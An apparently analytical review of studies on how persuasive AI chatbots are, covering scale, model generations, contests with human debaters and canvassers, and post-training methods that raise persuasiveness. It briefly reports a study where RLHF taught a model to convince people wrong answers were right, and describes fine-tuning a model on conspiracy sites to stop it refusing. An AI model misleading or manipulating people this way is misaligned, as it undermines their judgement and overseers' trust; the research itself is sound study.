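In a December 2025 paper in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues stress that scale matters less than post-training and prompting. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of them work, presents the same experiments in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published the same month, under the heading "The persuasiveness of AI models is increasing with scale."

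These two claims are compatible, because a slope can be clearly above zero and still be smaller than the gains from other methods. The UK AI Security Institute also reports that post-training increased persuasiveness more than size did, so the difference is mostly one of emphasis. But it overstates the evidence when it says that persuasiveness increases with scale for both the open models and those from frontier companies. The slope for the frontier companies' models is 0.32 pp, with an interval that includes zero. Readers could also take "increasing" to mean over time, since most of the report is about how models have improved since 2022 or 2023. The graph under this heading plots persuasiveness against compute, not release date.

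Whether scale matters less than post-training depends on how much of each one compares. Llama3-405B was 7.5 percentage points more persuasive than Qwen1.5-0.5B, more than twice the largest gain from post-training in the paper, but it used about 5,000 times as much compute. Hackenburg and colleagues compare post-training with a tenfold or hundredfold increase in scale beyond today's largest models. That comparison makes sense for predicting what frontier companies will do next, but less so for choosing between existing models of very different sizes.

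The abstract reports a 51% increase in persuasiveness from post-training, which matches the gain from persuasion post-training for the small Llama model in Study 2. Switching to the large Llama model instead raised the effect by 29% in that study and by 66% in Study 1, so even the 51% increase looks less dominant beside a large enough increase in scale. However, the large model takes about 50 times as much computation to pretrain and far more to run.

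Returns to scale diminish in conversation, as they do with single messages, but they aren't small. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.83 pp on the fitted line and takes far more extra operations than the last. The increase that ends at Llama3-405B takes about 500 times as many extra operations as the one that starts at Qwen1.5-0.5B. The two models are 3.7 tenfold increases apart, so the fitted line puts the total gain between them at 6.8 pp, which is more than the entire effect of a static message from GPT-4o.

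### Is the curve steeper than for single messages?

The single-message curve looked flatter at the top, but its average slope was no lower than that for conversations. Persuasion rose by 2.9 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters for single messages, and by 1.83 points per tenfold increase in compute for conversations.

Those two figures use different measures of scale. Developers often train larger models on more text, so a tenfold increase in parameters can mean more than a tenfold increase in compute. A simple line through the ten chat-tuned models in Study 1 rises by about 2.8 pp per tenfold increase in parameters, which is almost the same as for single messages. (The same method gives about 2.2 pp per tenfold increase in compute. The published slope is lower because it also uses Study 2 and gives more weight to the models with more precise results.)

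The two experiments differ more at the top of the range. In conversation, Llama3-405B was 3.3 pp more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, and GPT-4o was 3.0 pp more. With single messages, the commercial models were not clearly more persuasive than a version of the same Qwen model.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that scale may increase persuasiveness more in conversation than in static messages. A conversation brings out abilities that don't show in a short text, and it also requires more basic competence. A model that can write one clear message may still lose track of the argument by the fifth reply.

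The paper contains little direct evidence for this explanation, because it tested only GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 in both formats. The advantage of conversation was 0.66 percentage points greater for GPT-4.5, which probably used about five times as much compute. But the margin of error on that difference is nearly 2 percentage points, and the two results come from different studies that covered different issues.

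Imprecise measurement could also explain the difference. The message experiment could have missed a gap of 2, or perhaps even 3, percentage points between Qwen1.5-7B and the commercial models. The conversation study measured the same Qwen model more precisely because 1,138 people talked with it, about three times as many as read its messages, and the researchers could adjust for each person's starting opinion.

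A third possibility is that the commercial models' post-training made the single-message curve look flat at the top. In the conversation study, the slope for commercial models is also nearly flat. But the result for Llama3-405B, a chat-tuned model with about as much estimated compute as GPT-4o, fits the rising line for the smaller chat-tuned models.

Imprecision and post-training could together account for the difference, even if conversation gives larger models no special advantage. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to a static message or a conversation on the same issues, using the same chat-tuned models for both. If larger models have persuasive abilities that show up in conversation but not in short messages, the advantage of conversation over static messages should grow with model size.

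## Are newer frontier models more persuasive?

Newer models aren't always bigger. Size, training text and post-training may all have changed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, for example, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of scale. Comparing generations is still useful for forecasting. People talk to whichever models companies currently offer, so a steady rise in persuasiveness across generations would matter whatever caused it.

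Anthropic's 2024 study found that newer models were more persuasive than older ones among early Claude models. Two large projects have since tested models from 2025 and early 2026 and found them more persuasive than humans. It is less clear whether they were also more persuasive than the models they replaced.

### Seven models and a campaign video

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven commercial models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. Both experiments used the same two US proposals, one to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour and one to let illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents.

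The first experiment ran in August 2025 with 12,988 people. The chatbots argued for the tuition proposal or against the minimum wage proposal, regardless of what the participant already thought. In a typical conversation, the participant typed 68 words and the chatbot 614. In one conversation, the participant worried about the cost to taxpayers and about whether colleges had enough places. The chatbot replied that graduates later pay more tax and that many state colleges have empty places. The participant accepted the long-term benefits but still saw immediate problems.

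Most of the control group watched an unrelated video. On the tuition proposal, another group watched a 43-second campaign video of a human advocate making the case. The researchers also planned a minimum wage video, but because of a technical fault, participants saw a blank page instead, so the researchers moved them into the control group.

Participants gave their opinions on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For their main results, Chen and colleagues reduced these answers to whether or not each person agreed with the chatbot's side. These effects are therefore shares of people, which can't be compared directly with points on the 0–100 scales of the British studies.

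On tuition, the four models had an average effect of 20.3 pp (standard error 0.9), compared with 13.5 pp (standard error 1.3) for the video. The chatbots were clearly more persuasive, but a conversation could last more than eight minutes, and the video achieved two-thirds of their effect in 43 seconds. This is a realistic comparison for a campaign choosing between adverts and chatbots, but it doesn't show that a model is more persuasive than a person would be in the same format.

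The human figure for the minimum wage came from an earlier experiment by Chen, Kalla, Le and others, published in 2025, in which a campaign advert had an effect of 9.7 pp (standard error 1.6). The new participants were somewhat more liberal and more Democratic, so the researchers reweighted the old results to match them, which lowered the advert's effect to 5.9 pp. The models averaged 13.6 pp, so the reweighting roughly doubled their lead over the advert, from 3.9 pp (interval about 0.5 to 7.3) to 7.7 pp.

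### The ranking of the models

The second experiment, in November 2025, had 6,157 participants and newer models from three of the four companies. xAI's Grok 4 was the only model used in both experiments. This time, each chatbot argued against the participant's own opinion, so supporters of the minimum wage proposal heard the case against it and opponents heard the case for it.

The two experiments share two combinations of issue and side. The table gives each model's effect in percentage points, with the standard error in brackets.

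| Model | Month (2025) | For the tuition proposal | Against the minimum wage proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August | 22.4 (1.4) | 15.9 (1.2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November | 31.4 (2.3) | 16.2 (1.5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | August | 20.9 (1.3) | 14.1 (1.2) |
| Gemini 3 | November | 25.2 (2.2) | 13.4 (1.5) |
| GPT-4.1 | August | 19.0 (1.3) | 11.7 (1.1) |
| GPT-5 | November | 22.5 (2.3) | 14.0 (1.5) |
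| Grok 4 | August | 18.8 (1.3) | 12.7 (1.1) |
| Grok 4 | November | 19.1 (2.2) | 10.2 (1.6) |

Averaged over all four combinations in November, the effect was 18.7 pp for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (standard error 5.1), 15.6 pp for GPT-5 (2.9), 14.7 pp for Gemini 3 (4.2) and 11.8 pp for Grok 4 (3.0). The standard errors are large because each model's effect varied widely between arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect was 31.4 pp when it argued for the tuition proposal and only 7.1 pp when it argued against it.

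Chen and colleagues describe the ranking as stable, with Claude first and Grok last, but Claude's position depends more on the conditions than Grok's. Grok 4 had the smallest effect in every combination in November, and in August only GPT-4.1 on the minimum wage did worse. GPT-5 was slightly more persuasive than Claude when arguing against the tuition proposal (9.1 pp to 7.1 pp), and it came first overall when the models were simply told to persuade. Half of the conversations used a prompt that asked for facts and evidence, which helped Claude and hurt GPT-5.

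Refusals don't explain the ranking. The models argued their side in every conversation in August, and in November Claude declined once.

### Did general ability make the difference?

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capabilities have made models substantially more politically persuasive. In their earlier experiment, Claude 3.5 was not significantly more persuasive than a campaign advert. The newer models were more persuasive than adverts, and between the two experiments models had also become much better at mathematics, coding and expert-level exams.

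The comparison with adverts best fits this conclusion, but it spans two experiments with different participants. If the researchers had tested Claude 3.5 again in August 2025, they could have measured any improvement directly. Without that test, a larger lead over adverts could come from more persuasive models, more persuadable participants, or both.

The ranking doesn't fit the conclusion well. Chen and colleagues' first example of a leap in capability is Grok 4, which scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test across many academic subjects, about twice the score of OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier. But Grok 4 was the least persuasive model overall in both experiments. In August it did no better than GPT-4.1, an older model, and slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash, from Google's smaller and cheaper line.

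As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, model size doesn't predict the ranking either. Claude Sonnet came first both times, though it is Anthropic's mid-range model and Opus is larger. Differences in post-training could easily produce such a ranking, since each company trains its models to converse differently.

To find those differences in the transcripts, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 mini suggest what might separate persuasive conversations from unpersuasive ones, then had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on ten strategies. People shifted more in conversations with a strong call to action, such as a suggestion to phone a state representative, and less in those where the chatbot rebutted them or dwelt on uncertainty and tradeoffs. GPT-5 with the plain instruction used calls to action far more than any other model, and that combination of model and prompt was also the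 most persuasive in November.

Calls to action could be a result of persuasion rather than its cause. A chatbot probably suggests signing a petition when the other person is already starting to agree, and keeps arguing when they aren't. Chen and colleagues make the same point and treat the results as correlations. To test this properly, researchers would instruct some chatbots, chosen at random, to end with a call to action.

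### Grok 4 as a yardstick

Grok 4 was tested in both experiments, so it can serve as a baseline for comparing the generations. If xAI served the same model both times, any change in its score came from the participants, the task or chance, and the other companies' improvement can be measured relative to Grok 4. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 beat Grok 4 by 3.6 pp on tuition in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat it by 12.3 pp in November, a gain of 8.7 pp.

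| Change of model | Gain relative to Grok 4, tuition (pp) | Gain relative to Grok 4, minimum wage (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | 8.7 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

All six gains are positive and average 4.2 pp, which is some evidence that newer models persuade better. The evidence is weak because only Claude's gain on tuition is clearly larger than the margin of error, which is up to about 7 pp for each tuition figure and about 5 pp for each minimum wage figure.

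The six gains also aren't independent, because they all rely on the same few Grok 4 results. On the minimum wage, Claude and Gemini scored almost the same in November as in August. They appear to gain only because Grok 4's score fell by 2.5 pp, which could be chance. On the original five-point scale, the minimum wage gains for Claude, Gemini and GPT shrink to 0.03, 0.00 and 0.07 of a point, but Claude's gain on tuition is still 0.27.

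Even that result has an alternative explanation. In August, some people in the tuition conversations already agreed with the proposal and so couldn't switch to yes, whereas in November everyone who heard the case for it had started out opposed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be better with opponents than Sonnet 4 was with a mixed audience, and the experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

Some of the gain from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 could also come from size as well as the new generation, since Google sells Flash models as its fast, cheap option.

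### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

A short video is a weak test of how persuasive people can be, because the speaker can't respond to viewers' objections. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave human persuaders the same format as the models. In the first three experiments, participants discussed by text one of ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy or raise the state pension age, without knowing whether they were talking to a person or a model. The opinion questions and control chats were like those in the *Science* experiments.

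With a fourth experiment on charitable giving, the project covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, between October 2025 and May 2026. The 295 human persuaders came from several groups:

- **Ordinary participants** from Prolific.
- **Tournament winners**, also from Prolific, who had got through four rounds of an online persuasion contest.
- **Elite debaters** who had competed at world championships. Before the first experiment they each had about five practice conversations with real participants.
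- **Coached debaters**, 43 of the same people, who returned for the second experiment after training with a special tool.
- **Professional canvassers**, 19 people from a British fundraising firm with a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

The researchers tried hard to give the humans a fair chance. They offered bonuses of up to £1,000, paid the canvassers £140 an hour, and told them the issues a week ahead. The coaching tool let debaters talk with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their own past conversations had moved the other person. Debaters could also see what the AI would have written at any point in a conversation.

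The models were more persuasive than every group. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, quotes a lead of 4.1 pp over the coached debaters from the first version of the paper, which appeared in June. Coaching had narrowed the gap but did not close it. The models' lead over the canvassers was 5.9 pp (interval 4.3 to 7.5). The canvassers had an effect of 6.9 pp, so the models' effect in that experiment was about 12.8 pp, nearly twice as large.

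The rules of the chat may have favoured the models somewhat. Nobody could copy and paste, a rule meant to stop humans from using AI-written text, and human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, the coached debaters were as persuasive as it was. The project therefore shows that models are more persuasive than humans in typed conversations with strangers, where writing quickly is a large advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the models' lead may not hold in speech or against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

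In the first two experiments, slightly more people dropped out after being matched with a human than with an AI. The researchers recalculated the lead under the least favourable assumptions about who had left, and it stayed above zero.

### Did the newer models do better against the experts?

The project used six models: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. It apparently never tested ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4 in the same experiment, which would have allowed a direct comparison between models several generations apart.

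The dates suggest that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 were used only in the third experiment, the one with the canvassers. The researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, a median of 10 months after the first two experiments and 5 months after the third. Most conversations in the first two experiments therefore took place around November 2025, before those models came out. The third experiment used three models, presumably these. If so, participants were not randomly assigned to older or newer models, and a difference between the models could come from who took part and when.

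Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, reports that the company's two Opus models were the most persuasive, followed by the OpenAI, Google and xAI models. Claude also came first in Chen and colleagues' results, although they tested different Claude models on different issues. Two independent teams finding the same company ahead suggests a real difference between companies. The results don't show that newer models are more persuasive, because Opus 4.1, from 2025, was near the top alongside the newer Opus 4.6.

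Hackenburg and colleagues analysed each of the three experiments separately and found no meaningful differences between the estimates. If the models in the third experiment had been much more persuasive than those in the first two, the AI's effect should have been noticeably larger there. The experiments are easier to compare than most because they used the same ten issues, scales and type of control group. This is mild evidence against a large jump in persuasiveness between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, though a gain of a point or two could have gone undetected.

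The size of the models' lead over humans can't show whether newer models are more persuasive. The models beat the canvassers by more than they beat the coached debaters, but this could be because the newer models were better or because the canvassers were worse at this task. The canvassers normally raise funds by speaking to people, and arguing about the pension age in writing is a different skill.

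### Why did earlier reviews find a tie?

The December 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel found practically no average difference in persuasiveness between models and humans, with a standardized effect of 0.02. If opinions have a spread of 25 points on a 0–100 scale, as in the earlier invented example, the models' lead is half a point. On the same assumption, their leads over the coached debaters and the canvassers would be standardized effects of about 0.16 and 0.24.

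The difference between the meta-analysis and the newer results may not mean that models have become more persuasive. The meta-analysis covered older models, but its seven studies also differed in format and in the people the models were compared with. Its average near zero could include some studies where models clearly beat humans and others where they clearly lost, so it doesn't show that older models were only as persuasive as humans.

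In an online quiz experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than humans who had an incentive to succeed, whether steering people towards a right or a wrong answer. But the advantage of language models in that research depended on which model was used, and it faded over repeated interactions, while human persuaders did not become less persuasive.

Claude 3.5 was more persuasive than motivated humans in a quiz, but only as persuasive as a campaign advert in Chen and colleagues' earlier experiment. Beating humans is therefore a poor measure of how far models have advanced, because the result depends so much on the task and on the humans. The same model could go from a tie to a clear win if researchers replaced a polished advert with a less persuasive volunteer.

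### Comparing generations across experiments

Comparing effects across experiments has the same weakness, even when they use the same scale. In the 2025 *Science* experiments, models prompted to provide information had an average effect of 10.6 pp. In the canvasser experiment, newer models with the same kind of prompt had an effect of about 12.8 pp. Both used British participants and three questions on 0–100 scales, so persuasiveness appears to have risen by 2.2 pp in about a year.

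But the newer conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, compared with an average of nine in the *Science* experiments. They also covered different issues, and the 10.6 pp average included weaker models as well as the best ones of the time. Any of these differences could account for the 2.2 pp gap. Even the two versions of GPT-4o in the *Science* experiments differed by more than that.

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by including the same older model in every new experiment and randomly assigning participants to either it or one of the latest models. Chen and colleagues' work happened to include Grok 4 as such a model, but a company can update or withdraw a commercial model at any time. An open model such as Llama3-405B would be a better choice because anyone can keep an unchanged copy. Its effect has already been measured and is close to GPT-4o's. Newer models' leads over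 it could be compared across experiments as long as the issues and audience stayed similar.

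## How much does post-training add?

Post-training can make a model more persuasive, either by design (persuasion post-training) or as a side effect of the general training its developer gives it (developer post-training).

In the *Science* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the better of two methods of post-training for persuasion added 2.3 percentage points (pp) to the persuasive effect of open models but only 0.6 pp for commercial models. Two versions of one commercial model presumably differed only in the developer's post-training, yet their persuasive effects were more than 3 pp apart.

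### Imitating conversations and selecting replies

Study 2 of those experiments tested two methods on the small and large chat-tuned Llama models (8 and 405 billion parameters). One was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate successful conversations. The other used a reward model to choose among drafts.

The team chose about 9,000 conversations from Study 1 for SFT. They first excluded six models that had persuaded less well in conversation than GPT-4o did with a static message. From the rest, they kept the quarter of conversations in which people's final opinions most exceeded the predictions of a statistical model based on their starting opinion, the issue, and details such as age and party.

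The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained to predict, from any point in a conversation, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. At each turn, it chose among 12 draft replies.

The team tested four versions of each Llama model to measure each method's effect with and without the other. The table gives the persuasive effects in percentage points.

| Model | Neither method | SFT only | Reward model only | Both |
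|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Llama (8B) | 5.93 | 6.72 | 8.97 | 9.07 |
| Large Llama (405B) | 7.64 | 7.81 | 9.76 | 9.93 |

On average, the reward model added 2.32 pp (95% interval 1.89 to 2.75). SFT added 0.26 pp (−0.17 to 0.69), which isn't significantly different from zero, and combining the methods gave no significant extra benefit. The large model counts for more in these averages because twice as many people talked with it.

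The reward model alone raised the small Llama's effect by 3.04 pp and the large one's by 2.12 pp. These gains differ by 0.92 pp, with a margin of error of about 1.2 pp, so the method may work equally well for both.

With the reward model, the small Llama was more persuasive than the large Llama without it, and about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had an effect of 8.55 pp in the same study. In their preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues write that the reward model raised the small model's effect from about 6 to 9 pp, making it at least as persuasive as GPT-4o.

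But the small Llama relied on a fine-tuned GPT-4o to choose among its candidate replies at every turn. A laptop could run the small Llama but not the whole system. A small open model might work in GPT-4o's place, but the study didn't test one.

### Why might imitation have failed?

One likely reason is that it's hard to tell whether a conversation was persuasive or the person was easy to persuade. Suppose, using invented figures, that conversations differ in true persuasiveness with a standard deviation of 2 pp, while individual outcomes vary with a standard deviation of 15 pp. The top quarter of outcomes would be about 19 pp above average, but the conversations behind them would be only about 0.3 pp more persuasive than average, because nearly all of the difference would come from the people and from chance. A model that imitated those conversations perfectly would therefore gain about 0.3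 pp, which is close to what the team measured.

The reward model learned from equally noisy outcomes, but it had 56,283 conversations, including the failures. With that many examples, differences between people partly cancel out, and patterns that distinguish better replies from worse ones can emerge.

Imitation also can't help unless the examples are better than what the model already writes. The small Llama gained 0.79 pp from SFT alone and the large one 0.17 pp, which fits this idea, but neither gain is clearly different from zero.

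### Where does the 51% come from?

The 51% gain in the abstract of the *Science* paper matches the small Llama's rise from 5.93 to 8.97 pp with the reward model. The table shows the reward model's effect on every model the team tested it with.

| Model | Without reward model (pp) | With reward model (pp) | Change (pp) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Llama (Study 2) | 5.93 | 8.97 | +3.04 | +51% |
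| Large Llama (Study 2) | 7.64 | 9.76 | +2.12 | +28% |
| GPT-3.5 (Study 2) | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 | −3% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 (Study 2) | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 | −2% |
| GPT-4.5 (Study 2) | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 | +1% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 (Study 3) | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 | +3% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 (Study 3) | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 | +8% |
| GPT-4.5 (Study 3) | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 | +12% |
| Grok-3 (Study 3) | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 | +7% |

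The 51% is therefore close to the best case (the small Llama with both methods reached 53%), and it comes from the least persuasive model in the table. The same 3.04 pp gain would have been a 29% increase from GPT-4.5's higher starting point in Study 3. The 3.04 pp also has a margin of error of about 1 pp, so the true increase behind the 51% could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

The reward model added 2.32 pp to the two Llama models' average starting effect of 7.3 pp, an increase of about 32%. For the commercial models, the average gain was 0.63 pp (0.21 to 1.05) on a starting effect of 9.8 pp, or about 6%. That gain comes from Study 3, where the average was 0.80 pp, compared with −0.08 pp in Study 2.

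In Study 2, people talking with the commercial models were also more likely to quit when the reward model chose the replies (4.1%, compared with 2.8%). If everyone who quit in either study had kept their original opinion, the average gain would be 0.56 percentage points instead of 0.63.

### Choosing among similar replies

Selection helps only if the drafts differ. If all 12 make the same argument in slightly different words, even a perfect scorer can't improve the result much. A simple formula gives the expected gain from each choice:

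expected gain ≈ accuracy × spread × *m*

- **Accuracy** is the correlation between the scores and the drafts' true persuasiveness. It is 0 if the scorer is guessing and 1 if its scores match perfectly.
- **Spread** is the standard deviation of true persuasiveness among the drafts, in percentage points.
- ***m*** is how far the best of several random draws from a bell curve tends to be above average, in standard deviations. It is 1.63 for 12 draws and 1.87 for 20.

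If the scorer's accuracy is 0.4 and the spread is 0.5 pp, choosing the best of 12 drafts gains 0.4 × 0.5 × 1.63 = 0.33 pp per reply. Over a conversation of seven replies, the total is 2.3 pp if the gains add up. If another model's drafts are more alike, with a spread of 0.15 pp, choosing the best of 20 gains only 0.4 × 0.15 × 1.87 = 0.11 pp per reply, or 0.8 pp in total. These inputs are invented to match the measured gains for the Llama models and for the commercial models in Study 3, and other combinations would fit just as well.

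Each extra draft helps less than the one before. Going from 12 drafts to 20, as the team did between Studies 2 and 3, should raise the gain by about 15%, and going from 12 to 100 should raise it by about 54%. The extra drafts therefore can't explain why the commercial models gained 0.80 pp in Study 3 and nothing in Study 2. The difference could be due to chance, since the two confidence intervals overlap.

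Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models gained less than the Llama models because their developers' post-training makes their replies more consistent. If the reward model scored both groups' drafts equally accurately, the formula implies that the commercial models' drafts in Study 3 varied about 30% as much as the Llama models'.

The team's supplement compares how much the scores varied among each model's drafts, but this can't fully settle the question. The scores could vary little because the drafts are similar, or because the scorer can't distinguish a good reply from an excellent one, even if people would react to them differently.

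The results give little support to another possible explanation, that the commercial models were already near a limit on how far a conversation can move people. In Study 3, the two most persuasive models gained the most from selection, while the August 2024 version of GPT-4o gained only 0.27 pp despite having more room to improve. But the differences between these gains are small compared with their margins of error.

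The team thinks its results probably understate what a reward model can do. In each conversation, all the drafts followed the same randomly assigned persuasion strategy, such as telling stories or presenting evidence. A campaign could generate drafts for every strategy, so the reward model would choose from a more varied set.

### Two versions of GPT-4o

Developer post-training may matter more than any of this. Study 3 randomly assigned people to either the August 2024 or the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. The newer version was 3.50 percentage points more persuasive (2.91 to 4.09).

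Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the 3.50 pp gap between the two versions is larger than the 3.19 pp they would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute. But the 3.50 pp includes conversations in which the reward model chose the replies, while the estimate for compute excludes them. Without those conversations, the gap is 3.15 pp (2.32 to 3.99), about the same as the predicted gain from compute. That is still striking, because less than eight months separate the two versions.

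Random assignment shows that the newer version was more persuasive, but not why. The team assumed the versions were the same size because it had only one outside estimate of GPT-4o's compute. OpenAI hasn't said what it changed, and it could have done more pretraining or even used a different underlying model under the same name.

If post-training explains the gap, people outside OpenAI can't tell which part of it mattered. The newer version might, for example, have been better at following the instruction to persuade or at responding to objections. It also made more factual claims when prompted to use evidence. OpenAI may not have been trying to make the model more persuasive.

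Qwen1.5-72B allows a cleaner comparison because Alibaba's chat version and the researchers' chat-tuned version share the same pretraining. The 2.4 pp lead of Alibaba's version must therefore come from differences in post-training. This estimate has a margin of error of about 1.5 pp, but it is as large as the reward model's average gain for the Llama models.

GPT-3.5 also did better than its size would suggest. In Study 2, GPT-3.5 and the August 2024 GPT-4o had effects within 0.2 percentage points of each other, although GPT-3.5 probably used only about a fifteenth as much compute. Both compute figures are rough estimates, so this is weaker evidence than the Qwen comparison.

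General post-training might increase persuasiveness because it often rewards replies that people approve of. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns which replies people prefer, and the main model then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. A reply can score highly because it's correct or only because it sounds correct.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that RLHF made a model better at convincing people its answers were right, but no better at the tasks. People usually had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether the model's answers were right. After RLHF, their rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about reading passages and by 18.3% on programming problems. The experiment measured whether people believed an answer was correct, not whether they changed their political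 views. It shows that ordinary post-training can make a model more convincing by accident, but not that this happened to GPT-4o.

Commercial models can also be highly persuasive without a reward model for persuasion. In the contests with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues used commercial models and a prompt that asked for facts and evidence. In the first experiment, the elite debaters had an effect of 8.3 pp and the models beat them by 4.6 pp, so the models' effect was about 12.9 pp. The March 2025 GPT-4o had about the same effect with the reward model (12.74 pp, averaged over all eight persuasion strategies). The comparison is rough because the contests used different issues and longer conversations.

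### An experiment in which imitation worked

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* that SFT made a model more persuasive, which it had not done in the *Science* experiments. They then added preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two texts, but this made no measurable difference.

The 835 US participants read a text on each of ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation, and gave their opinion on the issue before and after reading. A control group read neutral texts. The others read texts tailored to their age, politics and values, written by GPT-4 or by one of three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

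The team first trained the Llama model on conspiracy websites because it otherwise still refused some requests to write persuasively. The second version also had SFT on persuasive arguments, and the third had both SFT and preference optimization. The table shows average changes in opinion on the study's own scale, not in percentage points.

| Source of the texts | Average change | Change minus control |
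|---|---|---|
| Neutral texts (control) | 0.056 | – |
| Llama, conspiracy training only | 0.103 | 0.046 |
| Llama, plus SFT | 0.178 | 0.122 |
| Llama, plus SFT and preference optimization | 0.185 | 0.129 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 | −0.002 |

Dalmiere and colleagues report these differences as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference divided by the spread of results. *d* was 0.30 for SFT compared with conspiracy training alone, and 0.03 for preference optimization compared with SFT. They also report that SFT increased the raw change in opinion by 73%. If the control group's change is subtracted, the effect is about 2.6 times as large with SFT as without it. That ratio is very imprecise because, before SFT, the conspiracy-trained model was barely more persuasive than the neutral texts.

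Nobody read texts by the original Llama model, so there is no control from before the conspiracy training. That training may have made the model a worse writer, in which case some of the gain from SFT could be a recovery from that damage. In the *Science* experiments, by contrast, SFT started with models that could already hold a persuasive conversation.

The training examples also differed. Dalmiere and colleagues used arguments from Anthropic's 2024 persuasion study, many of them by Claude models that probably wrote much better than a small Llama. Their model could improve by imitating better writing, even though the team hadn't selected the SFT examples for how well they persuaded people. The large Llama in the *Science* experiments could gain less from its examples, because many came from models about as persuasive as it was.

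The sizes of the gains are also hard to compare, because Dalmiere and colleagues averaged each person's results over ten issues, which reduces the spread and so increases *d*. Their *d* of 0.30 would be only about 0.1 on a single issue if people's responses to different issues were unrelated. The gain from SFT in the *Science* experiments would be about 0.02 if individual results had a spread of 15 points. The format also differed, since people in Dalmiere and colleagues' study read static messages and couldn't reply.

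The result for preference optimization is inconclusive. The 95% interval for its *d*, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about −0.18 to 0.24, so the method could have added most of what SFT did. Dalmiere and colleagues acknowledge that finding no significant difference doesn't prove two models are equally persuasive.

Their preference data may also have been too noisy to teach the model much. They ranked one argument for a claim above another if its reader's rating rose over two points more than the other reader's. In Anthropic's study, most ratings changed by one point or not at all, so these pairs depended on a minority of unusually large changes. The readers whose ratings changed that much may have been easier to persuade. The pairs also came from the same arguments as the SFT examples, so the model may have had little left to learn from them.

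There are other reasons for caution. GPT-4 was no more persuasive than the neutral texts, although the related GPT-4-Turbo was among the most persuasive models in the earlier single-message experiment. In the paper's supplementary analysis, GPT-4 is 0.127 above the control group for people with middling initial opinions, which is hard to reconcile with nearly identical group averages. Dalmiere and colleagues also didn't preregister the study, meaning they didn't publicly commit to their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They call this an oversight and say they set the plan before collecting data.

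The *Science* experiments had many more participants and a better baseline, so they provide stronger evidence about models that can already argue well. Imitation adds little for those models, but the results from Dalmiere and colleagues suggest that it may help a weaker model catch up.

### Likes, simulated audiences and reinforcement learning

Earlier evidence that training can make up for size came mostly from automated tests. In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) collected about 1.6 million pairs of company tweets with similar content but different numbers of likes. Both tweets in a pair usually came from the same account within 45 days of each other, so the wording might explain why one did better. The team used the pairs to train models and to create a set of tests called PersuasionBench.

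Larger models generally did better, but a smaller model with targeted training outperformed models that Singh and colleagues estimated to be 13 to 100 times its size, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The *Science* experiments later found a similar pattern with human participants. The tweet results are much less direct evidence of persuasion, because people can like a tweet without changing their minds. The smaller model also had an advantage in tests built from the kind of data it was trained on, although the team reports that its skills carried over to websites and debates.

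Reinforcement learning could add more than using a scorer to choose among a model's drafts. A scorer can only pick from what the model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more common. The model may eventually write arguments it would almost never have produced before.

Researchers have trained persuaders this way, but often with other language models as the audience. In *ToMAP* (2025), the persuading model earns a reward for how far each argument shifts a simulated person's attitude. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) also explores reinforcement learning, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the audience. Simulated people's reactions poorly predict which arguments real people find convincing, so a model trained on them may learn tactics that work only on other models.

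*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how researchers at Meta trained a reward model and used it to post-train AdLlama, a model that writes adverts. They evaluated AdLlama with A/B tests, which compare different versions on real users. But success with a short advert wouldn't show that the same training helps a model change someone's mind about immigration or tax.

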